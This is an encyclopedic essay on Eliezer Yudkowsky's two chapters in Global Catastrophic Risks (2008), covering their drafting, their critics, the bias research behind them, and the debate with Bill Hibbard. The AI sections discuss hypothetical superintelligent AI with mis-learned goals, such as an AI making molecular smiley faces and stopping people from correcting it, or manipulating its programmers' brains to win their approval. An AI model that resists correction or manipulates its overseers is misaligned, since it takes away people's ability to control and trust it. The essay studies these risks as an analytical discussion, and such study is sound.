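# Eliezer Yudkowsky's two chapters in Global Catastrophic Risks (2008)

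## The book and the drafts, 2006 to 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer on artificial intelligence (AI), contributed two chapters to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection of essays on the worst disasters that might befall humanity. Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic edited the book for Oxford University Press. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (chapter 5, pages 91 to 119), Yudkowsky surveys psychological experiments on errors of judgement and asks what they mean for people who study disasters. In *Artificial Intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (chapter 15, pages 308 to 345), he argues that an AI much more intelligent than people could destroy humanity or protect it, depending on the goals its makers gave it. He had drafts of both chapters by June 2006 and put them online straight away, two years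 before the book appeared.

### The volume

The idea for the book dates from 2004, when Cirkovic, of the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade, was spending time in Oxford. His co-editor, the philosopher Bostrom, was based at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The book came out on 3 July 2008 and has 576 pages, twenty-six contributors and a foreword by the cosmologist Martin Rees. Its subjects include supervolcanoes, asteroids, climate change, pandemics, nuclear war, biological weapons, nanotechnology and totalitarian government.

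The editors admitted that "global catastrophic risk" has no sharp definition. They used it loosely, for a risk that might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars is too small to count, while one that kills 10 million or costs 10 trillion dollars counts even if some region escapes unharmed. They left the definition vague for disasters between these figures. By this standard, many global catastrophes have already happened, including the Black Death and the two world wars.

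Bostrom and Cirkovic defined an existential risk as one that threatens to make Earth-originating intelligent life extinct, or to reduce its quality of life permanently and drastically compared with what would otherwise have been possible. An existential catastrophe could therefore leave survivors. Nobody recovers from one, though, so people can't learn from a first mistake and have to take any precautions beforehand. Such a catastrophe would be much worse than an ordinary global one, but the editors noted that how much worse depends on how much weight to give to the lives of people who might exist in future, which is a disputed question in ethics.

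The book has four parts: background, risks from nature, risks from unintended consequences, and risks from hostile acts. Yudkowsky's chapter on bias is in the background part. His chapter on AI is in the part on unintended consequences, between Edwin Kilbourne's chapter on pandemics and Frank Wilczek's on accidents with particle accelerators. The editors said their sorting of risks was often fairly arbitrary, but this placement suits Yudkowsky's argument, in which the disaster happens by mistake.

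In their introduction, the editors wrote that anyone serious about the subject ought to know every one of the biases that Yudkowsky describes. They were more guarded about AI, which they described as neither an ongoing nor an imminent risk and less widely accepted as a serious concern than pandemics, though in the long term it might be the main challenge to humanity's future. They defended including such a chapter on the grounds that many risks lack good statistics, and a book confined to the risks that have them would leave out many of the largest. The AI chapter runs to 38 pages, against 22 for climate change and 21 for pandemics, but the editors warned readers not to take page counts as a measure of how serious they considered a risk.

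### Yudkowsky and Friendly AI before the book

In 2006 Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Palo Alto, California, a non-profit that he and the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins had founded in 2000. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good had proposed that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further improvements, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this the "intelligence explosion", and later writers called it the Singularity, which gave the institute its original name. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk that such an explosion would end in catastrophe.

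Yudkowsky called the solution Friendly AI. In the printed chapter, the term means the field of knowledge people would need to deliberately build a powerful AI with a particular target. It also means the product of that knowledge, an AI created with specified motivations. He capitalized "Friendly" to distinguish it from the everyday sense of the word.

Yudkowsky had already used the term "Friendly AI" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a text of nearly book length that the institute launched on 15 June 2001, but he defined it differently there. It meant the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. This definition concerns outward behaviour, and Yudkowsky said explicitly that the term implied no particular internal solution. Even so, more than half of the text is about internal solutions, with sections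 on "ethical injunctions", "wisdom tournaments" and "shaper/anchor semantics", and it describes an architecture that someone might build. In the summer of 2006 he thought the field was still in a state of chaos, and by 2008 the term primarily meant a body of knowledge.

When Yudkowsky announced the drafts, he called the AI chapter the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI and asked that links to *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) point to it instead. Two days later, on 6 June 2006, he wrote to several mailing lists that he no longer espoused the ideas of the 2001 text and had moved on to different approaches and higher standards. He added that he would not enjoy seeing someone quote it as a warning, but that it was "a legitimate example of what not to do".

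### The drafts and their first readers

The earliest date attached to the AI chapter is January 2006. In the introduction to his draft of 31 August 2006, Yudkowsky explained that he cited so little on his main subject because, as far as he could tell, there were no major works to cite "as of January 2006" and virtually no discussion in the technical literature. The draft's reference list does include Good's 1965 paper, Vernor Vinge's 1993 paper on the Singularity and Bostrom's 2001 article on existential risks. People had therefore written about machines more intelligent than humans, and about extinction, but he could not find a major work on AI as a global catastrophic risk. His own *Creating Friendly AI* is not on the list.

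Yudkowsky sent out the drafts on 4 June 2006, in an email to eight addresses headed *Two draft papers*. Most of the addresses were discussion lists for AI researchers and for transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities. The AI chapter was then titled "Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk". Yudkowsky advised anyone reading both chapters to start with the one on biases. He said he might not have much time for further editing but could still correct gross mistakes.

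Bill Hibbard, whose proposal for benevolent machines Yudkowsky had quoted as an example of failure, quickly objected in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that Yudkowsky had confused a general framework for machine learning with one particular algorithm. Yudkowsky answered in the email of 6 June, explaining how Hibbard came to be in the chapter. The book's editors had asked him to quote specific people who held the views he was arguing against. He felt that he usually could not, because people had made the arguments in conversation or on email lists, and nobody expects an email written in half an hour to meet the standard of a journal article. After reading Hibbard's book online, he had searched Hibbard's articles for the same ideas so that he could cite a journal. Other AI researchers had made similar mistakes, he said, so Hibbard's inclusion owed much to where he had published. Yudkowsky would have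 liked to use Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematically exact proposal, but explaining it would have taken far too much space. He offered to add a footnote linking to Hibbard's reply, and the reference list of the August draft includes a later paper by Hibbard.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who also wrote the book's chapter on social collapse, replied in the same thread on 10 June. Hanson (2006) called the bias chapter excellent but questioned the other chapter's idea that a single, fairly isolated AI could change suddenly from negligible to overwhelmingly powerful. As he read the draft, it argued for this almost entirely on the grounds that an AI could rewrite its own code from scratch, whereas humans have not rewritten the human brain and natural selection has not redesigned its own workings. Hanson did not think that was enough, because an AI's code is only one part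 of the larger system that would let it improve, much as genes are one part of natural selection. He added that most innovation comes from ideas that many people share. To outrun everybody else, a lone AI would have to be enormously better at sharing knowledge within itself than with outsiders, and he saw no reason yet to think that likely. He also wrote that Yudkowsky, who repeatedly warned readers how easily they fool themselves about AI, seemed here to be relying on intuitions he had not spelled out.

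Yudkowsky posted the bias chapter's section on the conjunction fallacy to the SL4 mailing list. The fallacy is the error of judging a detailed story more probable than the same story with fewer details. Loosemore was debating the section on the list by 26 August (Loosemore 2006, *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*).

The AI chapter had its final title by 31 August. In the August draft Yudkowsky thanked thirteen people for comments, suggestions and criticisms: Michael Roy Ames, Eric Baum, Bostrom, Cirkovic, John K Clark, Emil Gilliam, Ben Goertzel, Hanson, Keith Henson, Hibbard, Olie Lamb, Peter McCluskey and Michael Wilson. Several were close to the project. Ames had set up the institute's Canadian branch, and Wilson was one of its researchers. Goertzel had praised *Creating Friendly AI* in a line printed at the front of that text. The list also includes the two men who had criticised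 the June draft most directly.

Both chapters were free to read online. The institute hosted them as PDFs, and Yudkowsky's website still offers them, each labelled as a draft, with a 2007 copyright line and a licence that lets people copy and distribute the text unaltered.

In 2007 the drafts reached bloggers, who were more interested in the chapter on biases. Ben Casnocha's *Heuristics and Biases* (2007), a blog post from May, says that Yudkowsky had given him a copy. Casnocha, a young entrepreneur, thought it the best discussion of the subject he had read, accessible to a lay reader but grounded in experiments, and he summarised it bias by bias. *Existential Risks* (2007), a June post on another blog, pointed to both PDFs but excerpted only the bias chapter.

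In August, with the credit markets in trouble, the finance blog Naked Capitalism applied the draft chapter to investing, a use Yudkowsky had not written it for. Its post *On Cognitive Biases and Markets* recommended the draft as a very useful primer and quoted its passages on floods and on overconfident experts as a guide to how investors misjudge rare, large losses. In the comments, Yves Smith explained that institutions value the same security differently because they have different objectives, incentives and regulators, and an anonymous reader concluded that this left very little for psychology to explain. The post also shows that more than one version of the draft was circulating, because it credits a remark about people on flood plains to Kunreuther and colleagues (1993), while the draft dated 31 August 2006 and the printed book both credit Kates (1962).

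### What changed in print

The opening sections of the AI chapter are noticeably shorter in the book than in the August draft. Yudkowsky had complained in June that space was a major issue, which probably explains most of the cuts.

In the draft, Yudkowsky contrasted his two chapters. He described cognitive biases as settled science, for which he need only quote the literature. AI belonged "to the frontier, not to the textbook", so he had analysed it from his own perspective and given his own conclusions. The book omits this passage, including the remark about January 2006 at its end, so readers of the printed chapter are not told plainly that the argument is largely his own. Nearby, the draft called AI the hardest of the book's risks to discuss, while the printed chapter calls it "probably" the hardest.

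Another cut removed a paragraph from the draft's introduction about someone who pushes a button, confident that it does something harmless, and causes a global catastrophe. In two later sections of the printed chapter, Yudkowsky still writes of "the button" as though he had already introduced it.

The book also lacks an exchange with an imaginary magazine illustrator, who has drawn a giant insect from space carrying off a woman. Told that such an alien would surely prefer other insects, the illustrator replies that advanced aliens could re-engineer themselves to like soft skin. Yudkowsky answers that they could, but would not want to. The book makes the same point in its section on Friendly AI, where he says that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder. The institute's Korean translation, *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향*, follows the August draft, so it keeps an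 opening anecdote about Yudkowsky's father, a physicist, that the book leaves out.

The bias chapter changed less from Yudkowsky's 2006 draft, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*. The published version has British spelling and some tighter wording. Yudkowsky added a footnote explaining that the 44 per cent four-year survival rate for new businesses covers every kind of business, including small restaurants. Another footnote qualifies his statement that humanity has never encountered an extinction event, which he gives as a reason why people may underestimate the risk of one. Cirkovic had pointed out to him that the eruption of the Toba supervolcano, around 73,000 BCE, may count as a near miss, since genetic evidence suggests that only a few thousand people survived. Yudkowsky included the correction and added that the eruption predates writing, so it is not part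 of historical memory.

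## The chapter on cognitive biases

Yudkowsky argues that hardly anyone would destroy the world deliberately, because even people with wicked plans need a world to carry them out in. He concludes that if somebody does destroy the Earth, it will probably be by mistake, and that anyone who assesses such dangers should know how human judgement goes wrong. His evidence comes mostly from heuristics and biases, the branch of psychology that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in the 1970s. Researchers in this field look for systematic errors, or biases, and use them to work out which mental shortcuts, or heuristics, cause them. These shortcuts usually give decent answers quickly.

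Yudkowsky wants the same person to have both the psychological knowledge and the technical expertise. Physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded fifteen because they had left a reaction in lithium-7 out of their calculations. He doubts that a psychologist who could not read the equations would be much use in checking such work.

### The expert on Substance P

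Yudkowsky imagines an explosive, Substance P, that would wreck the planet if it received a strong enough radio signal. A caller asks the scientist who discovered it, and has studied it for thirty years, how strong the signal would have to be. The scientist says the threshold is probably about 4,000 terawatts. When the caller asks for a 98% confidence interval, the scientist is 99% sure that the threshold is above 500 terawatts and 99% sure that it is below 80,000. The scientist says 10 terawatts is impossible. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an early landmark in estimating the odds of nuclear accidents, used the same method of questioning. According to Yudkowsky, the method contains at least two major mistakes.

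One reason the interval comes out too narrow is the order of the questions. The expert's first answer, 4,000 terawatts, acts as an anchor. To find a lower bound, the expert moves down from that number until a figure sounds improbable, then stops. The expert finds the upper bound the same way, moving up. But the truth may lie well beyond the first figure that sounds improbable. For example, 10 terawatts might be enough to set off the substance.

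Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated anchoring in 1974 with a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 15 or 65 while their subjects watched. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 15 and 45% among those who saw 65, even though the number came from an apparently random device.

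Anchoring has held up well since. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Dan Schley and Evan Weingarten pooled 2,601 results and found an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large and stayed large after they adjusted for journals' preference for positive findings. But the effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number, when people had a financial incentive, or when experimenters tried to counteract it. Yudkowsky wrote that incentives, warnings and real-world settings reduce anchoring slightly or not at all, which now looks too strong.

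For evidence from real-world settings, he cites a supermarket study in which a sign saying "Limit 12 per customer" led shoppers to buy more cans of soup. Brian Wansink and two colleagues published it in 1998 in *An Anchoring and Adjustment Model of Purchase Quantity Decisions*, along with another field experiment and two laboratory studies. Critics later challenged more than 50 of Wansink's publications, and journals had retracted 13 of them by October 2018, after allegations that included data manipulation. No journal appears to have retracted the soup paper. A retraction would not prove the result wrong, as The Conversation's *Retraction of a journal article doesn't make its findings false* points out, but the study now needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

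Anchoring may also not work in the way that the Substance P story requires. If people adjust away from an anchor and stop too soon, hurrying them should leave their estimates closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, which reports four preregistered studies with 898 participants. In one study, people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was either double or half the true figure. The hints moved the average estimate by more than 1,500 kilometres, but a time limit made no significant difference, and the other three studies found no effect of time either. The case is not quite the same, because the experimenters supplied these anchors, whereas the Substance P expert comes up with the anchor. But Yudkowsky cites no experiment that compares the two orders of questioning, so his account of why the bounds are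 too narrow is a reasonable guess.

It is much safer to say that the intervals would be too narrow. Yudkowsky doesn't name the second mistake in the example, but it is presumably taking the expert's 98% at face value. Alpert and Raiffa asked people for 98% confidence intervals on quantities such as total US egg production. Of 1,000 true values, about 20 should have fallen outside the intervals, but 426 did. When they asked another group for "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values, the truth still fell outside 38% of the time. In a further experiment, long explanations and feedback reduced the misses from 34% to 19%, still far more than 2%. Experts are overconfident too. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed, and gave bounds that were supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the seven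 intervals contained it.

Yudkowsky infers that when an expert calls a disaster a million-to-one chance without actuarial data or a calculation from a precise, well-confirmed model, the true odds are probably more like 20 to 1. He adds that this is not an exact conversion. It could hardly be exact, because nobody has a track record of extinction forecasts to check, and people's errors in estimating egg production or embankment failure can only suggest how far off such forecasts might be.

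Yudkowsky also extends anchoring to films. Journalists writing about AI mention the *Terminator* movies as if they were a historical precedent, a mistake he calls "generalization from fictional evidence". He argues that if a number seen on a wheel can shift a judgement, a whole film should shift it more. Schley and Weingarten's results give this little support, because they found weak or no effects from numbers that people come across in passing. He also attributes the mistake to availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which seems a better explanation. In one study, people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, though disease kills about 16 times as many. A follow-up found that such errors closely tracked what newspapers chose to report.

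### Linda and the detailed forecast

Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 88 undergraduates to rank eight statements about her by probability, and 89% of them put "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". This can't be right. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so for any two statements A and B,

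p(A and B) ≤ p(A).

The students seem to have judged how well each statement resembled the description, a shortcut psychologists call representativeness, and the extra detail improved the resemblance.

Professional forecasters also make the error of judging two events together more probable than one of them alone. At a conference in the early 1980s, one group of analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and gave significantly higher figures. Applying this to extinction risks, Yudkowsky argues that vivid scenarios attract money that would do more good spent on more general defences. The public might pay more for diplomacy to prevent a Chinese nanotechnology war than for a defence against nanotechnological attack from anywhere.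 He also argues that detailed reassurance deserves suspicion. If humanity is safe only because of A, B, C, D and E, the failure of any one of them could be fatal.

People tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. Seven independent events that each have a 90% chance will all happen only about 48% of the time, while at least one of seven independent events that each have a 10% chance will happen about 52% of the time. Extinction is like the second case, because any one of the disasters in the book, or one that nobody has thought of, would be enough to cause it.

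Richard Loosemore (2006), in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, objected to the section about two hours after Yudkowsky posted it to the SL4 list on 3 May 2006. He argued that in ordinary conversation, someone who hears "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" will take the first to mean that she is not a feminist. On that reading, the popular answer, that the second is more likely, breaks no rule of probability. He had a different explanation for experiments in which separate groups each see one version. In one of these, students who were asked about a Californian earthquake that caused a deadly flood rated it more likely than other students rated a deadly flood anywhere in North America. Loosemore suggested, as a possibility that would need testing, that the flood group had never thought of earthquakes.

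Yudkowsky replied in August that this was an "old, old, old alternative hypothesis" which experiments had refuted many times. By then the argument had moved on to a bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. The player picks a sequence of colors and wins $25 if it turns up in 20 rolls. Of 125 students playing for real money, 65% preferred GRGRRR to RGRRR, even though GRGRRR contains RGRRR and so cannot come up without it. Loosemore tried the problem and also picked the longer sequence. He explained that he had looked at the proportions of green and red and overlooked the length. Yudkowsky answered that judging by the proportions is exactly what representativeness means.

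In May the bet was among the material Yudkowsky had cut from the chapter. In his draft of 31 August he restored it, spelled out the "not a feminist" reading, and presented the bet as the experiment that rules that reading out. He doesn't mention Loosemore, but the timing suggests a connection. The bet also answers a complaint in The New Atlantis (2009). Its reporter heard Yudkowsky give a talk on the same theme and objected that "plausible" does not mean "probable", but the students who bet on the die did not have to interpret either word.

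Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later ran the best test of the Linda problem, in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). They split 1,032 people into groups that each saw only one description, so that nobody could infer anything from the difference between them. Out of 100 people like Linda, one group estimated that about 10 were bank tellers, and another estimated that about 19 were bank tellers and feminists. Changing the wording to "bank tellers and are feminists", to rule out a loose reading of "and", made no difference. But the effect did not appear for a second character, a bohemian dropout called James who might be a Republican and an artist.

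This rules out Loosemore's first explanation but not his second, since people in separate groups may well imagine different things. Someone asked only about bank tellers, for example, may not picture feminist ones. That hardly matters for the chapter, because a forecaster who underrates the chance of a flood because earthquakes never came to mind has still made the mistake Yudkowsky was warning about.

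How often people make the error varies with the study and the conditions. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave students the two-statement version of the Linda problem, which 85% had answered wrongly in Tversky and Kahneman's study. Only 58% did so here, and 33% when a right answer earned $4. When students could earn the $4 and also discuss the problem in groups of three, 10% answered wrongly. Money may have mattered less than this suggests, because *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 3,276 people, found an average benefit from payment of only 0.19 standard deviations. Discussion looks more promising, and committees that assess catastrophic risks already use it. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, found that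 adults comparing draws of poker chips made the error even when they knew the exact odds, although such errors are rarer than in judgements about people.

### Hindsight

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) based an experiment on a real lawsuit. A city had decided not to hire someone to watch a drawbridge, and the question was whether it should have foreseen that a blockage there would cause a flood. The instructions defined the city as negligent if the foreseeable probability of a flood was above 10%. Of the people who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood so unlikely that no precautions were necessary. Of those who also knew that a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent. A third group got the same information as the second, with an explicit instruction to avoid hindsight bias, and 56% of them found the city negligent.

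Yudkowsky infers that people looking back on a disaster badly underestimate how much it would have taken to prevent it. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal stiffened in the cold. There had been warning signs, but without hindsight, engineers would have had to deal with every warning that looked equally serious to save the shuttle. People also learn lessons that are too specific. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US authorities banned box-cutters from aeroplanes. They might instead have concluded that unforeseen disasters happen and that it is worth preparing for them in general.

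### Numbers too large to feel

Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked three groups how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Kahneman's explanation of this "scope neglect" is that people picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. The economist Michael Hanemann suggested in 1994 that respondents may instead have seen little difference between the three figures because the survey also described them as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population.

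Other results in the chapter show that people respond only weakly to changes in numbers. When researchers raised the stated death rate from chlorinated drinking water by a factor of 600, the amount people would pay to avoid it rose by a factor of four, from $3.78 to $15.23. Yudkowsky concludes that if the expected toll of a disaster goes from 10 million deaths to 100 million, our determination to stop it does not grow tenfold. Our feelings about a technology can also mislead us about its risks, an effect psychologists call the affect heuristic. Telling people about a technology's benefits makes them rate its risks as lower, even when the information has no bearing on risk. Yudkowsky gives himself as an example. He had once expected more good from AI than from any other technology, and had felt no anxiety about it.

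Yudkowsky suspected that the idea of extinction distorts people's thinking more than large numbers do. He said that people who would be horrified by a plan to destroy Paris will calmly discuss the end of humanity, or remark that perhaps the species doesn't deserve to survive. He admitted that his evidence was anecdotal, since no one had yet done experiments on the psychology of existential risk, and said that someone should.

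In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants thought that extinction needed preventing, so they took it more seriously than the people in Yudkowsky's anecdotes. But most of them saw a bigger difference between the first two outcomes than between the last two. They were right if only immediate deaths count, since the first difference is four times as many deaths as the second. More participants found extinction uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences, or told them that the survivors' descendants would have a wonderful future. People seem to respond to the number of deaths here but leave out the generations who would never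 be born. Whether that is a bias depends on the disputed ethical question that the book's editors raised in their introduction.

### Waiting for somebody else

In the last experiment, from social psychology, Latané and Darley (1969) let smoke seep under the door of a room where people were sitting. People who were alone reported it 75% of the time. When three people were in the room, someone reported it only 38% of the time. If each of the three had independently had a 75% chance of reporting it, at least one would have done so about 98% of the time, so being in a group made people much less likely to act. Subjects sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time. People feel less responsible in a group, and they take the others' attempts to appear calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

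People sometimes asked Yudkowsky why more people weren't doing something about an existential risk if it was real. He replied that one possible reason was that they were all busy asking that question.

Later evidence shows that crowds don't always fail to help. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and help was more likely when more bystanders were present. But a street fight is easy to recognize, whereas smoke coming under a door might be harmless. A disaster that has never happened before is probably more like the smoke, because people could be unsure whether it was an emergency.

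### Biases as ammunition

Yudkowsky worried that his chapter might make its readers worse at thinking. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and to examine unwelcome arguments much harder than welcome ones. In experiments on gun control and affirmative action, Taber and Lodge found that politically knowledgeable people were more prone to this, because they had more ammunition against the other side. Learning a list of biases also gives readers more ammunition, and those who use it only on opponents will find a bias behind every uncomfortable argument and change their minds more slowly than before. Yudkowsky therefore avoided discussing the research on overconfidence with people until he had explained confirmation bias to them.

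Yudkowsky tells readers to refute an opponent's factual errors before diagnosing the psychology behind them. If there are no factual errors, the psychology doesn't matter. For example, we can learn how often asteroids hit only from astronomy and the historical record, not from a critic's view that a novel about an asteroid strike is immature and apocalyptic.

Yudkowsky had some trouble following this rule himself. In the May 2006 message that contained his section on Linda, he wrote that *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book of predictions, had far too many details to be true. He then conceded that he ought to pick one detail and argue that it was wrong, since otherwise one could say the same of a physics textbook. He also said that he had only come across heuristics and biases in 2003, and then had to throw out all his earlier futurism and start again.

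The published chapter gives an example of what Yudkowsky threw out, his former belief that he could say there was a 90% chance of somebody developing AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year. This now seemed to him "complete gibberish", and he could not say where he had got the numbers.

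## The chapter on artificial intelligence

Yudkowsky begins this chapter, like the other, with an error of judgement that people make. He writes that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. To guess what another person will do, we imagine being that person, and this works because human brains are so alike. Natural selection keeps them alike because a complex adaptation can't evolve unless nearly everyone carries the genes it needs. If an adaptation needs ten genes and only half the population carries each one, only one individual in 1,024 has all ten.

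An AI doesn't have to share any of this machinery. Yudkowsky imagines a map of all possible minds, with humanity as a tiny circle in one corner. He says two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

People seem to imagine nonhuman minds as having human limits even when they know better. Barrett and Keil (1996) studied people who firmly believed that God could be in many places at once. When these people retold stories in which God rescued someone, they described him as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Other people read the same stories with an all-seeing computer called Uncomp in place of God, and they made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

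People also underestimate what intelligence can do, because the word makes them think of Einstein compared with other humans rather than humans compared with mice. Guns are a product of intelligence, which weakens the objection that intelligence is no match for a gun. Persuasion and long-term planning are also products of intelligence, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why a superhuman AI should be good only at chess and mathematics.

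### Capability and motive

Yudkowsky calls the leap from what an AI could do to what it would do the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy". His example is the argument that because a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. He finds the fallacy on both sides of the debate over building AI. Some people argue against it because AI could wipe out humanity, and others argue for it because AI could invent medicines that save millions. Both groups leave out the step where the AI decides to do these things.

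Even "motive" is a rather human idea, so Yudkowsky uses the more general idea of an optimization process, a system that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. When a friend drives him to the airport through a strange city, he can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict any of the turns. Natural selection is also an optimization process, although it has no mind.

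Yudkowsky wants AI researchers to find one powerful design that they have solid grounds to expect will have good effects, a task he calls Friendly AI. They don't need to predict where optimization processes in general will end up, which would be hopeless. Engineers likewise make chips that multiply by choosing designs they understand, even though no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program does even simple multiplication.

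People often told Yudkowsky that a reliably friendly AI was impossible, since a powerful AI could rewrite its own code and remove any constraint. He answers that being able to change its goals wouldn't give an AI a reason to, any more than he has a reason to take a pill that would make him enjoy murder. The AI might still change its goals by accident. He suggests that it might check changes to its own code much as engineers check chips with 155 million transistors, using mathematical proofs that a computer verifies step by step.

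This is a fair answer to the claim of impossibility, but only for an AI that already has the right goals. Proving that a chip multiplies correctly also requires an exact definition of multiplication, and nobody has an exact definition of a good future.

### The wrong goal and the wrong code

Yudkowsky divides failed attempts at Friendly AI into two overlapping kinds. In a philosophical failure, people try to build the wrong thing, so they would help no one even if they succeeded. In a technical failure, the AI doesn't work the way its makers think it does.

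His example of philosophical failure is an AI with communism as its goal. The early communists, many of them intelligent and well-meaning, predicted that communism would make workers happier and better off, and judged that this would be good. An AI could correct a false prediction. Even one built before Copernicus could have stopped believing that the Sun orbits the Earth. But if programmers make communism itself the goal, rather than the well-being it was meant to produce, the AI has no reason to give it up on learning that it makes people miserable.

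Yudkowsky compares giving an AI a goal with programming a chess machine. Programmers who want a machine to play better than they do can't choose its moves for it, so they program it to search for winning ones. In chess, though, everybody agrees on what winning is. Yudkowsky shows why a fixed political programme would be a bad goal for an AI, but doesn't say what a good goal would be.

As an example of technical failure, Yudkowsky tells a story about the US Army, which wanted a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it then classified the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tried it on different photographs, it did no better than chance. The tank pictures had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so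 the network had learned to recognize the weather.

This story may be apocryphal, as Yudkowsky notes in a footnote, where he adds that he could find no first-hand report. Fraser (1998), whose version he cites, says the same and adds that this "doesn't really matter". A 1992 paper quoted in the blog post *Detecting Tanks* already calls the story a legend. Its source may be only a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin raised at a conference in the 1960s.

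Yudkowsky needs the story only as an illustration, though it was an awkward choice for an author who had warned against generalizing from fiction. Any set of examples fits more than one rule, and testing a network on more pictures from the same source won't reveal which rule it has learned.

### The argument with Hibbard

Yudkowsky uses the tank story to criticize a proposal in Bill Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). Hibbard wanted to train simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as the emotions that guide their learning.

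Yudkowsky asks whether a machine built to seek human smiles would count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling human. If it did, a superintelligence might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Nobody would notice the fault early on, because a weak AI can get smiles only by doing what people want. The fault would appear once the AI was powerful enough to make smiley faces in bulk, and by then it could also stop anyone from correcting it.

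Hibbard objected on 5 June 2006, the day after the drafts went out. He wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than any human, which would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular smiley faces. On his web page, he called the example contradictory because it requires an AI that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a smiley from a face.

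"The AI *is* the code," Yudkowsky replied the next day. An AI doesn't get to review its code and reject it if it seems wrong. Its goal is whatever the training produced, and nothing makes it follow what its programmers meant. Even a network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same tank photographs, would have learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks, which looks stupid only to someone who knows what the programmers wanted. A young AI couldn't make molecular smiley faces, so no one would have had a chance to mark them as mistakes.

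This answers the charge of contradiction, because an AI could know that a smiley is not a person and still make billions of them if its goal counted them as successes. But Hibbard was right that programmers can train even a simple network to reject smiley faces once someone has thought of them. "You are not demonstrating a general problem," Hibbard answered. Yudkowsky had shown that good behaviour during training doesn't guarantee good goals afterwards, but he hadn't shown that every learned goal would go wrong, or how often to expect one to.

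Hibbard also complained that he had since improved the idea. In his 2004 version, the machine keeps learning what human happiness looks like and uses people's agreement to check whether it is right. People could keep correcting this machine after its training, a relevant difference that Yudkowsky did not see. The correction would work only until the AI could manufacture their agreement or change its criteria for who counts as human.

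An obvious remedy is to program an AI to do what its makers mean, but Yudkowsky considers this a major technical challenge in its own right and thinks it could also go wrong. If "what we mean" were defined as whatever leaves the programmers most satisfied with the code, a superintelligence might satisfy them by rewriting their brains.

The dispute led to a footnote in the chapter that links to both men's arguments. In the footnote, Yudkowsky reports Hibbard's view that the tank story doesn't apply to reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) in general, and says that the 2004 proposal supersedes the one he quotes. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) explained that the 2001 article was mainly about the politics of safe AI and described a technical solution only informally.

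### The reactor under the stadium

Yudkowsky thinks people might not have time to notice and fix a badly designed goal, because an AI could keep redesigning itself, a process called recursive self-improvement, and so set off Good's intelligence explosion.

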